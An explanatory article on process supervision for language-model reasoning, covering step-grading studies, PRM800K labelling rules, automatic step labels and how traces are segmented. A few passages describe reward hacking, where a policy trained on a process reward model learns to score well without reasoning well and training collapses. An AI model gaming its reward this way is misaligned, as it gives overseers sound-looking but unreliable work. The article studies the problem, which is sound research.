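# Who decides the right steps when a model's reasoning is graded step by step

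## What does it mean to grade a model's reasoning step by step?

Process supervision means training or evaluating an AI model by giving feedback on each step of its written reasoning. Outcome supervision, the simpler alternative, gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers developed both mainly on mathematics problems, where a computer can check the final answer instantly but marking the working takes some judgement. Schoolteachers who give marks for working face the same difficulty when a pupil gets the right answer by a method that isn't in the mark scheme.

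### The trace

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the question and its own output so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same model can write different solutions to the same problem. Any working the model writes before or with its answer is called its trace, or chain of thought.

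The working is useful because each new token depends on the lines already written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and then made the clues fit. A model that first wrote a trace went through the clues one by one, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

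A small algebra problem will serve as the example from here on. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used this problem to show the screen on which people marked a model's steps. Route A follows the working on that screen, with a last line to finish it:

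1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

The fraction is 14/35, which does equal 2/5.

### Two kinds of feedback

Under outcome supervision, a program compares the model's answer, 14, with a stored answer, and the whole trace gets a single mark. Under process supervision, each of the six lines gets its own mark. Suppose the model fails to double the 7 when it multiplies out the bracket, so that line 5 reads 5x = 6x − 7 and the answer comes out as 7. The outcome mark is "wrong", which doesn't show where the error is. The step marks show that the first four lines are correct and the fifth is wrong.

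Outcome supervision also makes the opposite mistake, giving full marks to a trace that contains an error but reaches the right answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens in a setting where a program can check every line. They trained a model that is tiny by current standards (124 million parameters) on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school word problems. On the hardest test problems, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check on syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because a line used the wrong quantities. It would be rash to apply the 31.6% rate to a commercial system, since it comes from a small model and artificial problems. But the result shows that a model trained only on valid working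 can still reach a right answer through invalid working.

The drawback of grading each step is the extra work. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, point out that solutions in two standard test sets for step grading average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so marking them takes several times as much work as checking answers. This may be partly why the best-known published training recipes rely mainly on outcome supervision. Puduppully and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded correct answers and proper formatting without looking at the content of the reasoning, and Kimi K1.5, whose developers relied largely on the final answer.

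The argument for the extra effort of grading each step is partly about accuracy and partly about control. On control, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says the method trains a model to produce a chain of thought "that is endorsed by humans". The phrase leaves open which humans, and whether they would endorse more than one way of solving the problem.

### Models that do the marking

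People cannot mark every trace that a model writes in training, which may run to millions. So developers train a second model to predict the marks. An outcome reward model, or ORM, reads the problem and a whole solution and predicts whether the solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model, or PRM, reads the problem and the steps so far and scores the latest step. In symbols, for a problem p and a solution with steps s₁ to s_T, an ORM gives one number, R(p, s₁, …, s_T). A PRM gives T numbers, one for each step, where the score of step t is

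r_t = R(p, s₁, …, s_t).

A step's score depends on the steps before it, as it should. For example, "so 5x = 6x − 14" is a good step after line 4 of Route A but makes no sense on its own.

The meaning of r_t varies between PRMs, which causes a fair amount of confusion. It can be the probability that the step is correct, or the probability that a solution that has got this far will reach the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these "correctness" and "value" in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

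Developers usually estimate value with rollouts. A rollout is a completion sampled from a model, starting either from the problem or from a partly finished solution. In the procedure described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model continues the solution N times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer, so no person has to read the step. For example, if eight continuations are sampled after line 4 of Route A and six of them end in 14, line 4 scores 6/8, or 0.75.

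A step's value does not always match its correctness. A true statement will have a low value if it leads a weak model into a long, error-prone calculation, while a false one can have a high value if the model tends to catch and repair it two lines later. Value also depends on which model writes the continuations, so an unusual but sound step may score badly because that model seldom completes the solution from there.

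### What the scores are for

One use of a PRM is to choose among solutions that a model has already written. The model writes N solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores each one, and the system keeps the best, a method called best-of-N. This requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. They noted that this slightly favours short solutions. Six steps at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.74, and twelve to about 0.54. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used the score of the last step instead and found it marginally better than the product in their tests.

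The gains from selection can be large for a weak model. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human labels and used it to select among a one-billion-parameter model's candidate solutions. The model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 14.6% with one candidate to 31.7% with 256. Much of that gain came from having more candidates, since taking the most common answer, with no reward model, fell short of the PRM by at most 6.9 percentage points. For larger models, this simple vote was harder to beat.

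Step scores can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training procedure makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule for choosing the next step given the steps so far. An outcome reward gives the policy a single number at the end of the solution, while a PRM gives it a number at each step, which in principle provides much more precise information about what to do differently.

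Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Much of the trouble comes from reward hacking, where the policy finds ways to score well without reasoning well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Reward hacking can ruin training quickly. When Gadetsky and colleagues used a PRM trained on human step labels as the only reward for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed in under 50 iterations. The same model completed training with their label-free PRM, but reward hacking still occurred when they used that PRM with a general-purpose model of the same size.

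A marking error has a more lasting effect in reinforcement learning than in selection. If a PRM gives a good method a low score during selection, the system picks another solution, and the model can still use that method on the next problem. In reinforcement learning, the same low score makes the model less likely to use the method again, and after enough training it may stop using it. So it matters much more in reinforcement learning who decided what a good step looks like.

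### Three decisions in one grade

A tick beside line 4 of Route A depends on three decisions, which different people or programs may have made at different times.

One decision is where to cut the trace into steps, which is called segmentation. Route A has six steps because the model happened to write it in six lines. If the model had combined lines 4 and 5, there would be five steps, and a mistake in the multiplication would make the whole combined step wrong. *TRACES* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a step, and Zheng and colleagues add that a step in a mathematical derivation is fundamentally different from a step in the execution of a computer program.

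Someone also has to decide which steps a solution should contain. This list of steps is the decomposition of the task, and an expert can write it before any model has attempted the problem. For the fraction problem, the expert might list four steps: name the numerator, express the denominator in terms of it, set up the equation, and solve. Most teachers would accept that list. Not every grading system has one, but a labeller working without a list may still have a rough one in mind.

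Someone must also decide whether a given step is good, and that requires a definition of "good". Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and a step earned a positive mark only if it was correct and made progress towards the solution. If someone writes "2/5 is the same as 4/10" in the middle of Route A, the line is true but doesn't advance the solution, so it is neutral under those rules. A grader who checked only for truth would pass it.

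Puduppully and colleagues ran a checker on iGSM that has explicit rules for all three. Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity and counts as a step. The software that generated the problem also produces a map of it, which lists the quantities the answer depends on and the inputs each one needs. A step passes if it uses exactly those inputs, relies only on quantities already defined, and gets the arithmetic right. The steps can come in any order the map allows. In one problem, a manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, 21 in both cases, and a step calls for the number of glands. The checker fails a trace that uses the number of manatees instead, even though the result is correct.

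It is unclear whether that failure is fair. The model may well have used the wrong quantity and got lucky. But the problem states that the two numbers are equal, and replacing a quantity with its equal is ordinary algebra. Both readings fit the same line of text, so the checker has to choose one, and the 31.6% figure rests in part on such rulings.

### Another way to get 14

Route A is not the only way to do the fraction problem. Here is Route B:

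1. The fraction equals 2/5, so write it as 2k/5k.
2. The denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, so 5k = 3(2k) − 7.
3. So 5k = 6k − 7.
4. So k = 7.
5. The numerator is 2k = 14.

Route B is as valid as Route A and one line shorter. Substituting x = 2k into Route A's equation, 5x = 6x − 14, and halving both sides gives Route B's equation, 5k = 6k − 7. A grader who works through the algebra can see that the routes differ by a change of variable.

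A grader who compares lines, however, will find most of the expert's listed steps missing from Route B. It never gives the numerator its own letter, never writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 or anything like it, and never cross-multiplies. Apart from the letter, its third line matches the slip that ruined Route A earlier (5x = 6x − 7), and its fourth line matches the wrong answer that the slip produced, even though both lines are correct in Route B.

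Outcome supervision gives both routes full marks because both end in 14. Process supervision grades the lines in between, so someone must first decide what those lines should be. If Route A is the answer key, it is unclear how Route B should be graded.

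## Who chose the steps in the experiments that founded the method?

Two studies, one at DeepMind in 2022 and one at OpenAI in 2023, established the approach to step grading. DeepMind's researchers gave the people marking the steps a worked solution to each problem, while OpenAI's researchers withheld solutions to avoid biasing the marking towards one route. Both teams had to decide what a step is and what makes one good, and systems from 2026 still use some of their answers.

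### DeepMind's word problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, each with a human-written solution and a whole-number answer. A step was a line of text, and the last line gave the answer. The model learned this layout from GSM8K's solutions, so the people who wrote those solutions also decided, probably without meaning to, how much reasoning goes into one step.

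In the study's main comparison, the people who wrote GSM8K's solutions also supplied the steps. The "process-based" model learned by imitating those solutions, and nobody marked its steps during training. The "outcome-based" model started from five worked examples and then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and gave the most common answer. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% for the process-based model and 23.5% for the outcome-based one.

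The two models differed more in their working. For each model, the researchers took 200 problems with correct final answers and asked two annotators to check every line. The trace error, the share of these solutions with at least one bad line, was 11.4% for the imitator and 19.8% for the outcome-trained model, averaged over the two annotators. These rates fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators see it, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one annotator is enough. The imitator has the lower rate under either rule, but the choice of rule changes each figure roughly fourfold, which is more than the choice of training method does.

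The annotators gave the same verdict on a whole trace 87% of the time, but most of the traces were fine, and two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the training data, where annotators looked for the first bad line, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap to the final answers. A solution with a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut mistake, whereas the faults in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. This is a problem for grading Route B, because a right answer with debatable working is the kind of case on which their annotators agreed least.

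One of their examples shows how such a disagreement could arise. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the right answer, 12. The quoted sentence is nonsense, although all the arithmetic is right. The researchers, who picked this example because it was bad, counted the trace as wrong. That's fair if the working is meant to teach a child, but it is harder to say what the mistake was if the trace is judged on whether the model worked out the right quantities in the right order.

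The researchers also printed five randomly chosen traces that annotators had marked as incorrect. Some contained real errors. In a problem about a bread seller, the model subtracted the wrong number of crates, got the wrong remainder, and then subtracted again in a way that cancelled the error. But in a problem about starfish and clownfish, an annotator had marked a blank line before the final answer as the first mistake, and the researchers considered the trace correct. The blank line was graded because every line counted as a step.

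### A worked solution on the screen

In another part of the DeepMind study, people marked steps to provide labels for training a PRM. Annotators saw the problem, GSM8K's solution and a solution from the model, and had to find the first line with a "major mistake". The instructions defined this as a line "where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every line before the first major mistake counted as correct, and every line from there on counted as incorrect.

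This definition doesn't penalise Route B, because all five of its lines are true and a solver wouldn't need to undo any of them. But to apply the second part of the definition, annotators had to imagine how a solution might continue, and the continuation on their screen was the easiest to imagine.

There is some evidence that the worked solution influenced the annotators. At first the researchers also asked them to write a corrected version of the mistaken line. They found that the corrections tended to stay too close to GSM8K's solution, even when the model's earlier lines followed a different but valid approach. The researchers list this among side observations that they say they checked much less carefully than their main results, and they give no count. Writing a correction is also a different task from marking a line. Still, this is the most direct evidence in either study that a reference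 solution draws people back to its own approach.

The researchers also used their own judgement to decide whose marks counted. They tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the paper's authors had independently agreed on the first major mistake, required at least three matches out of four, and admitted 21 people. They later dropped four of the 21, whose marks agreed with other annotators' less than 75% of the time, and cut problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data, leaving 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

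The researchers found mostly plain errors in the dropped annotators' work, so it would be wrong to say they dropped people for having different tastes. But the entrance test used only solutions on which the researchers were unanimous. It tested whether candidates could spot clear mistakes, but not how they would treat an unfamiliar method.

The resulting PRM was only slightly better than an ORM. When each was used to choose among the imitator's solutions, trace error was 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, and the ranges overlap almost completely. The ORM's scores matched the human step labels more often (85% of steps) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, though they warn that this may hold only in mathematics. If they're right, a model trained only on final-answer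 labels can learn something close to the annotators' judgement of steps.

### OpenAI's PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a harder set of high-school competition problems, and collected many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Each step was again a line, this time because the researchers chose that format. They collected solutions from their model, kept those with the right final answer, and used them to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to write one step per line. They wanted the steps to be easy for software to separate, and they intended the training to teach only the layout, not new skills. The model still determined where each step ended, because it placed the line breaks.

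The researchers made the opposite choice to DeepMind's on alternative routes. They didn't show labellers reference solutions, because they wanted to avoid "biasing them towards one particular path to the solution". Labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them sort out their own misunderstandings. An answer reveals much less than a worked solution, but it could still mislead a hurried labeller. Someone who knows that the answer to the fraction problem is 14 may hesitate at the line "so k = 7" in Route B, where k is half the numerator.

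Labellers gave each step one of three marks. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it was easy to verify. It was positive if it also made progress. All other steps were negative, so a true statement could get the same negative mark as a false one if the labeller found it unreasonable or hard to check.

The instruction sheet for the main phase of labelling, which OpenAI released with the data, defines these words more plainly. It calls the marks great, okay and bad. A great step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify. If the labeller would need pencil and paper, the step is bad, because the model hasn't explained it well enough. A step that relies on a theorem is fine if a quick web search finds the theorem, and bad if the theorem is more obscure. Great steps are also insightful, meaning "reasonable things a smart human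 might try while solving the problem".

These rules are lenient about which route the model takes. A step that leads in the wrong direction can still be rated great, provided the direction wasn't obviously wrong, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. The rules are much stricter about legibility, which could count against an unusual method. A graduate student can check line 4 of Route A at a glance, but an equally sound step from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics might take five minutes and a sheet of paper to check, and under the instructions the labeller would mark it bad.

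Labellers also had to use their own judgment about whether a step made progress. In the sheet's example, a problem asks for the last digit of 2 to the power of 10,000, and a model might list the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first few lines are great because they help to reveal a pattern, but at some point the model is just stalling and its lines become okay. The sheet puts that point anywhere between the 6th and the 10th power and lets the labeller choose, adding that nobody has to be "100% systematic" about grey areas.

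In the sample record that OpenAI published to explain the data format, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The second line of the model's solution is a plan to factor both numbers into primes and look for the primes they share, which is also the method in MATH's own solution. The labeller marked this line neutral, meaning correct but making no progress. Another labeller could easily have marked it positive, since the instructions count setting a direction as a contribution. Either mark is defensible, which is a good reason not to treat 800,000 such marks as simple measurements of correctness.

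### Who the labellers were

OpenAI has described process supervision as rewarding reasoning that humans endorse. In a talk OpenAI published in July 2023, Hunter Lightman said those humans included mathematics and physics PhD students, whom the team ended up recruiting because they wanted a job like a teaching assistant's that paid a little better.

The labellers also had to agree with OpenAI's researchers. Before the main phase, every labeller marked 30 screening questions for which the researchers had already decided which steps it was reasonable to call incorrect. Only those who matched the researchers at least 75% of the time joined the main phase. After that, each round of labelling included 10 to 20 problems that served as hidden tests. The researchers removed people whose marks drifted too far and used the common mistakes to write teaching material for the rest. This was sensible quality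 control, and the data would probably have been much noisier without it. But it also taught the labellers to share the researchers' view of what counts as reasonable, wherever the researchers had one.

A model also influenced the labels, because its ratings helped determine which solutions people saw. In the main phase, the researchers showed labellers the wrong-answer solutions that their latest PRM rated most highly, expecting these to improve it the most. Labellers stopped at the first negative step in each solution. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. The steps that labellers approved were mostly the sound openings of solutions that later went wrong. They saw far fewer complete solutions that reached the right answer in an unusual way.

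In an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, people had more control over the steps. Labellers saw several candidate next steps at a time and could write their own if all of them were bad. Lightman and colleagues dropped this approach because it was cumbersome. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress, or in bad steps that constantly needed correcting.

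### What the labels achieved

Trained on these labels, the PRM picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. In his talk, Lightman gave 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The comparison between the two reward models is imperfect because they trained on different solutions, and the ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's.

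The researchers checked whether one of the judgement calls mattered by scoring solutions with neutral steps counted first as good and then as bad, combining the step scores in two different ways each time. Three of the four results fell between 77.4% and 77.8%, and the fourth, 78.2%, became the headline figure. So it made little difference where labellers drew the line between great and merely okay. The researchers did not run the same test on the line between okay and bad, where the pencil-and-paper rule applied. The measure was the number of right final answers, so a PRM could do well on it while marking down some valid methods, as long as another correct solution was available to pick.

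Some evidence suggests, however, that the PRM could recognise solutions it had rarely seen. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The model solved it in only about one attempt in a thousand, but the PRM ranked a correct attempt first. The researchers chose this example because it makes the PRM look good, and a solution can be rare because it is long and error-prone, even if its approach is standard. Still, a grader that accepted only one standard solution might well have missed it, so withholding the reference solutions may have helped.

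### How the decisions passed to other hands

The OpenAI study itself began to replace human labellers with a model. Repeating the labelling for a series of controlled experiments was too expensive, so the researchers had their large PRM mark the work of smaller models. They counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. In these experiments, which used the same solutions for every method, process supervision beat outcome supervision at every dataset size. But the smaller models learned the labellers' standards only indirectly, through a model trained on the labellers' marks and a cutoff the researchers had set.

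Cost was the main reason for moving from human to automatic labels. Lightman said in his talk that the cost of human labels rises in proportion to their number, and that people who can label harder mathematics are harder to find. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) give the same reason in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*.

The best-known replacement was Math-Shepherd, which *Athena* (2025) says estimates each step's correctness without human supervision. It uses the rollouts described earlier, so each step's label depends on an answer key and the model that finishes the solutions, known as the completer, rather than on a person's judgement. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the gap in quality between these labels and human ones to the completer's mistakes.

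Another option is to give the labeller's job and instructions to a language model. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for a system that searches for documents before it answers a question. The research team wrote the marking criteria, and a model called QwQ-32B applied them to each step. The team then checked 50 traces by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. One criterion was whether reasoning adds new and useful information, which is very close to OpenAI's idea of progress. This criterion was no easier for models to apply consistently. When a stronger model re-marked the same kind of step, it agreed with QwQ-32B hardly more often than chance would predict.

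Some systems add specialist knowledge by having people write the rules in advance. V and colleagues describe RvLLM, which has its own language for experts to write checks for their field. They note that a full set of rules takes a long time to write, and that rules can fail because of harmless differences in wording, such as "2 hours" and "120 minutes". A rubric, or list of criteria, leaves more to the grader. In *FaithMed* (2026), for example, a judge model scores each step of a medical answer against the criteria that apply at that point.

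Rubrics have brought back the list of expected steps, which neither founding study formally had. Increasingly, a model writes the list. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rubrics supplied from outside to rubrics that a system generates for each problem. One such system, AutoRubric-R1V, looks for patterns that successful solutions share and turns them into an ordered list for that problem, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). No expert has to choose a solution method. The list comes from what the model already tends to do when it succeeds, so a correct but rare method is unlikely to shape it.

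Using rubrics to reward individual steps is also quite new. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which matches each criterion to the step it concerns, reports that earlier rubric methods in reinforcement learning gave each solution a single total score.

Other methods label steps without having a human or model read and judge them. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took their labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers scored a step higher when the router put more of its weight on the networks it selected, and lower when that weight varied a lot within the step. They then trained a PRM to predict these scores.

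The researchers' PRM equalled or beat two other automatic methods in every comparison across six benchmarks and five models. But to test whether routing was related to good reasoning at all, they compared it with the scores of existing PRMs, so the standard for a good step still came from those older graders.

Researchers can also derive step scores from final answers alone. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2024 system, AlphaMath, that worked this way. In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) did it differently, training a small model to predict from a whole solution whether it succeeds, then dividing the predicted success among the steps according to how much each contributed. A decisive step therefore scores much higher than a harmless restatement. OpenAI's labellers drew much the same distinction between positive and neutral steps, but here it comes from a formula, and the people who chose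 the formula decided what "good" means.

Most of these designs were in use side by side in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues listed human labels, rollouts, automated verification, outcomes and a model's own uncertainty as current sources of step labels. Human labels now mainly support the other sources. Zheng and colleagues mention a 2025 system, ActPRM, that sends people only the steps on which its automatic signals are uncertain, and another, MedS³, that grew its medical training data from about 8,000 human-curated examples. People also still write many of the criteria that models apply.

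The table sets out who makes each decision in the main designs.

| Design | Who cuts the trace into steps | Who lists the expected steps | Who judges each step | Use in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking with a reference solution (Uesato and colleagues) | The model, copying the line breaks in GSM8K's solutions | Nobody formally, but annotators see one worked solution | Annotators who passed the researchers' test | Human labels serve mainly as starting data, checks and baselines |
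| Human marking without one (Lightman and colleagues) | The model, after training to write one step per line | Nobody; labellers see only the final answer | Labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions | As above |
| Rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) | Researchers, through a splitting rule | Nobody; an answer key fixes the end point | A completer model | Common |
| Model as judge (*PRO-Step*) | Researchers, through the format for reasoning, searching and answering | Nobody; researchers write general criteria | A language model | Common |
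| Rubrics (*FaithMed*, AutoRubric-R1V) | Varies | Experts, researchers or a model | Usually a language model | Growing, with more rubrics now machine-written |
| Signals from routing or outcomes (Deng and colleagues, Bao and colleagues) | Researchers, through a splitting rule | Nobody | A formula that the researchers chose | Outcome signals date from 2024 or earlier; routing signals are new in 2026 |

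## Where does one step end and the next begin?

Whoever divides a trace into steps also affects its grade, because the grader marks each step separately and the system then combines the marks. Even an entirely sound argument can score higher or lower when it is divided into more steps.

### How the cuts change the score

Lightman and colleagues noted that multiplying step scores favours short solutions. This happens even when the reasoning is the same. If a PRM gives every step of a sound argument 0.95, the product is 0.81 when the argument is written in four steps and 0.60 when it is written in ten. Taking the lowest step score instead gives 0.95 in both cases.

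The table compares four ways of combining scores, where a sound step scores 0.95 and a bad one 0.20.

| Rule | 4 sound steps | 10 sound steps | 4 steps, one bad | 10 steps, one bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Sum | 3.80 | 9.50 | 3.05 | 8.75 |

Averaging the step scores favours padding, because a bad step lowers the average less when there are more good steps. Adding the scores favours padding even more. Ten steps with one mistake score more than twice as much as four correct steps.

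Multiplying the step scores would be fair if the scores were accurate enough. When someone splits a step in two, each half should be more likely to be correct than the whole step, and exact scores would keep the product the same. Each of the ten small steps would need a score of about 0.98 to match the four-step version. The product penalizes smaller steps when a PRM gives them about the same score as large ones.

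The minimum step score also depends on a solution's length when the grader makes mistakes, because one wrongly failed step is enough to lower it. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of sound steps at random, at least one step will fail in 19% of sound four-step solutions and 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

Verbose reasoning tends to score lower when a grader multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum of noisy scores, and higher when it averages or adds them. Terse reasoning puts more to check in each step, and OpenAI's pencil-and-paper rule can count against it. In the fraction problem, if each line scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for Route B's five lines and 0.74 for Route A's six, so a system that picks the higher product would choose Route B because it is one line shorter.

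### Line breaks and marker words

According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work splits reasoning into steps at every blank line. This takes almost no effort and works on any text. There are many variants. *PACR* (2025), for example, starts a new step at every line break or full stop, and joins any fragment shorter than five tokens to the step before it.

Models put blank lines around equations for layout, so the blank lines often fall in the middle of a step. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show a small model simplifying one term of an equation in complex numbers. Cutting at blank lines splits this one piece of work into several steps, one of which consists of the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and can't sensibly be marked right or wrong. *Reasoning Jury* warns of similar cuts through computer code and lists of cases, and reduces them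 by cutting only where the blank line follows the end of a sentence.

A rule can also work differently from one model to the next. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the software looked for blank lines. If a model followed the instruction exactly, the software counted its whole solution as one step. Across four models, the study had to exclude between 0% and 14% of steps. The earlier study it was trying to reproduce had split solutions at marker words and excluded none of its 1,474 steps.

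Marker words, such as "Now" or "So", tend to open a new stage of an argument. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a rule that splits reasoning at these words, using 545 traces from a seven-billion-parameter model answering hard science questions. 91.5% of the resulting pieces matched the cuts that another language model, GPT-5 Mini, made in the same traces, and nearly all the rest were too long. The agreement is good, but GPT-5 Mini had also helped choose the marker words, so the two sets of cuts weren't independent. Each model had its own list of marker words, and the study did not test the rule on programming tasks.

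Shorter pieces of reasoning are more uniform, but there are more of them to mark. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted pieces by the kind of mental process they contained and found only one kind in 82.2% of paragraphs. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the share of pieces with only one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the average number of pieces per trace from 112 to 182.

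For training, clean boundaries between steps may matter less than having enough text in each step. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained models to leave out unnecessary steps and compared several ways of defining a step. Splitting by sentence noticeably lowered accuracy. Chunks of about 350 tokens gave the best overall results, ahead of splitting at line breaks, even though a fixed length ignores meaning. The experiment tested shortening solutions, so it doesn't show which way of splitting them would produce the fairest marks.

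There is little direct evidence for the line-break rule. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that few studies have validated any rule for dividing reasoning into steps, and cites the human labels in PRM800K as a sign that paragraph breaks often match natural stages of reasoning. But OpenAI's researchers had trained the model that wrote PRM800K's solutions to put one step on each line, so the dataset can't show where an ordinary model's line breaks fall.

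### Cutting where the model is unsure

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, look for the points where the model had a real choice to make. For each token, they record the probability that the model gave to the token it actually wrote:

c_i = p(token i | problem, all earlier tokens).

They cut the solution wherever c_i falls below a threshold, which they set so that 2% of all tokens fall below it. For the 2%, they cite a 2011 work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. That is a weak reason for choosing a number that determines how many steps a solution has.

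The cuts rarely fall at line breaks. Only 2.7% did in the mathematics data. Tokens inside mathematical expressions made up under 4% of the text but contained 21% of the cuts. In Route A, low model confidence about how to multiply out the bracket would trigger a cut in the middle of line 5, where the earlier slip happened. In computer programs, 80% of the cuts fell in the comments, mostly where the model was planning the next lines.

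The team labelled these steps with rollouts, trained a PRM on the labels, and scored each solution by its lowest step score. The better of their two mathematics PRMs beat two earlier open PRMs in three of four best-of-N comparisons. They also used the PRM during generation to choose among the most likely next tokens whenever the model's confidence was low. On 500 MATH problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 25.0% to 28.6% and another's from 38.8% to 42.0%. Math-Shepherd's PRM, used in the same way, reached 27.6% and 41.0%.

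It is hard to say how much of this comes from the cuts. The rival PRMs had different training data, and the team reports building its data for under 70% of the rivals' cost partly because it used fewer rollouts per step or fewer models. One of the team's tests suggests that the exact position matters little once the PRM is trained. When choosing among 64 solutions, the better PRM was right 90.45% of the time if it scored them at low-confidence tokens and 90.22% if it used five random positions. The other PRM did better at the random positions, with 86.96% against 85.82%. The team takes this as a sign that its PRMs generalise well. That may be so, but the result also weakens the case for choosing the positions carefully at that stage.

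Other researchers have had trouble with this type of rule. *TRACES* notes that cutting by uncertainty often splits steps between equations and requires access to a model's internal probabilities. *Believe Your Model* (2026) found that cutting only at uncertain tokens made the steps far too short, and had to add a minimum length. The cuts also depend on which model writes the solution. A stronger model would be uncertain in fewer or different places, so the same solution would have different steps.

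### Letting the model divide its own reasoning

In StepWiser, Xiong and colleagues taught models to mark their own steps as they write. They first defined a step. It should have one purpose, its lines should follow from each other without interruption, and a new step should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving an equation to checking the answer. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, then divided correct solutions according to these rules. The researchers kept only the divisions that left the text unchanged and fine-tuned smaller models on them.

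The smaller models solved problems as well as before, in fewer steps. The average fell from 9.6 steps with blank-line cuts to 6.0 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 9.9 to 6.8 for one with seven billion. Rollout labelling therefore takes much less compute, because each step needs its own set of continuations (16 in this study). In one comparison, the number of steps to label dropped from about 5.5 million to 3.5 million.

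StepWiser also provides the cleanest test of whether segmentation affects a grader's quality, because it trains the same kinds of judge on both sorts of step. The judges were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,500 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 32.4 out of 100 with blank-line steps and 36.1 with self-made ones. With a different way of labelling steps, the scores were 31.0 and 36.2. For a simpler judge that gives a verdict directly, segmentation made almost no difference (27.5 against 27.2). Switching from the simpler judge to the reasoning one had a larger effect than changing the segmentation, adding about nine points with self-made steps.

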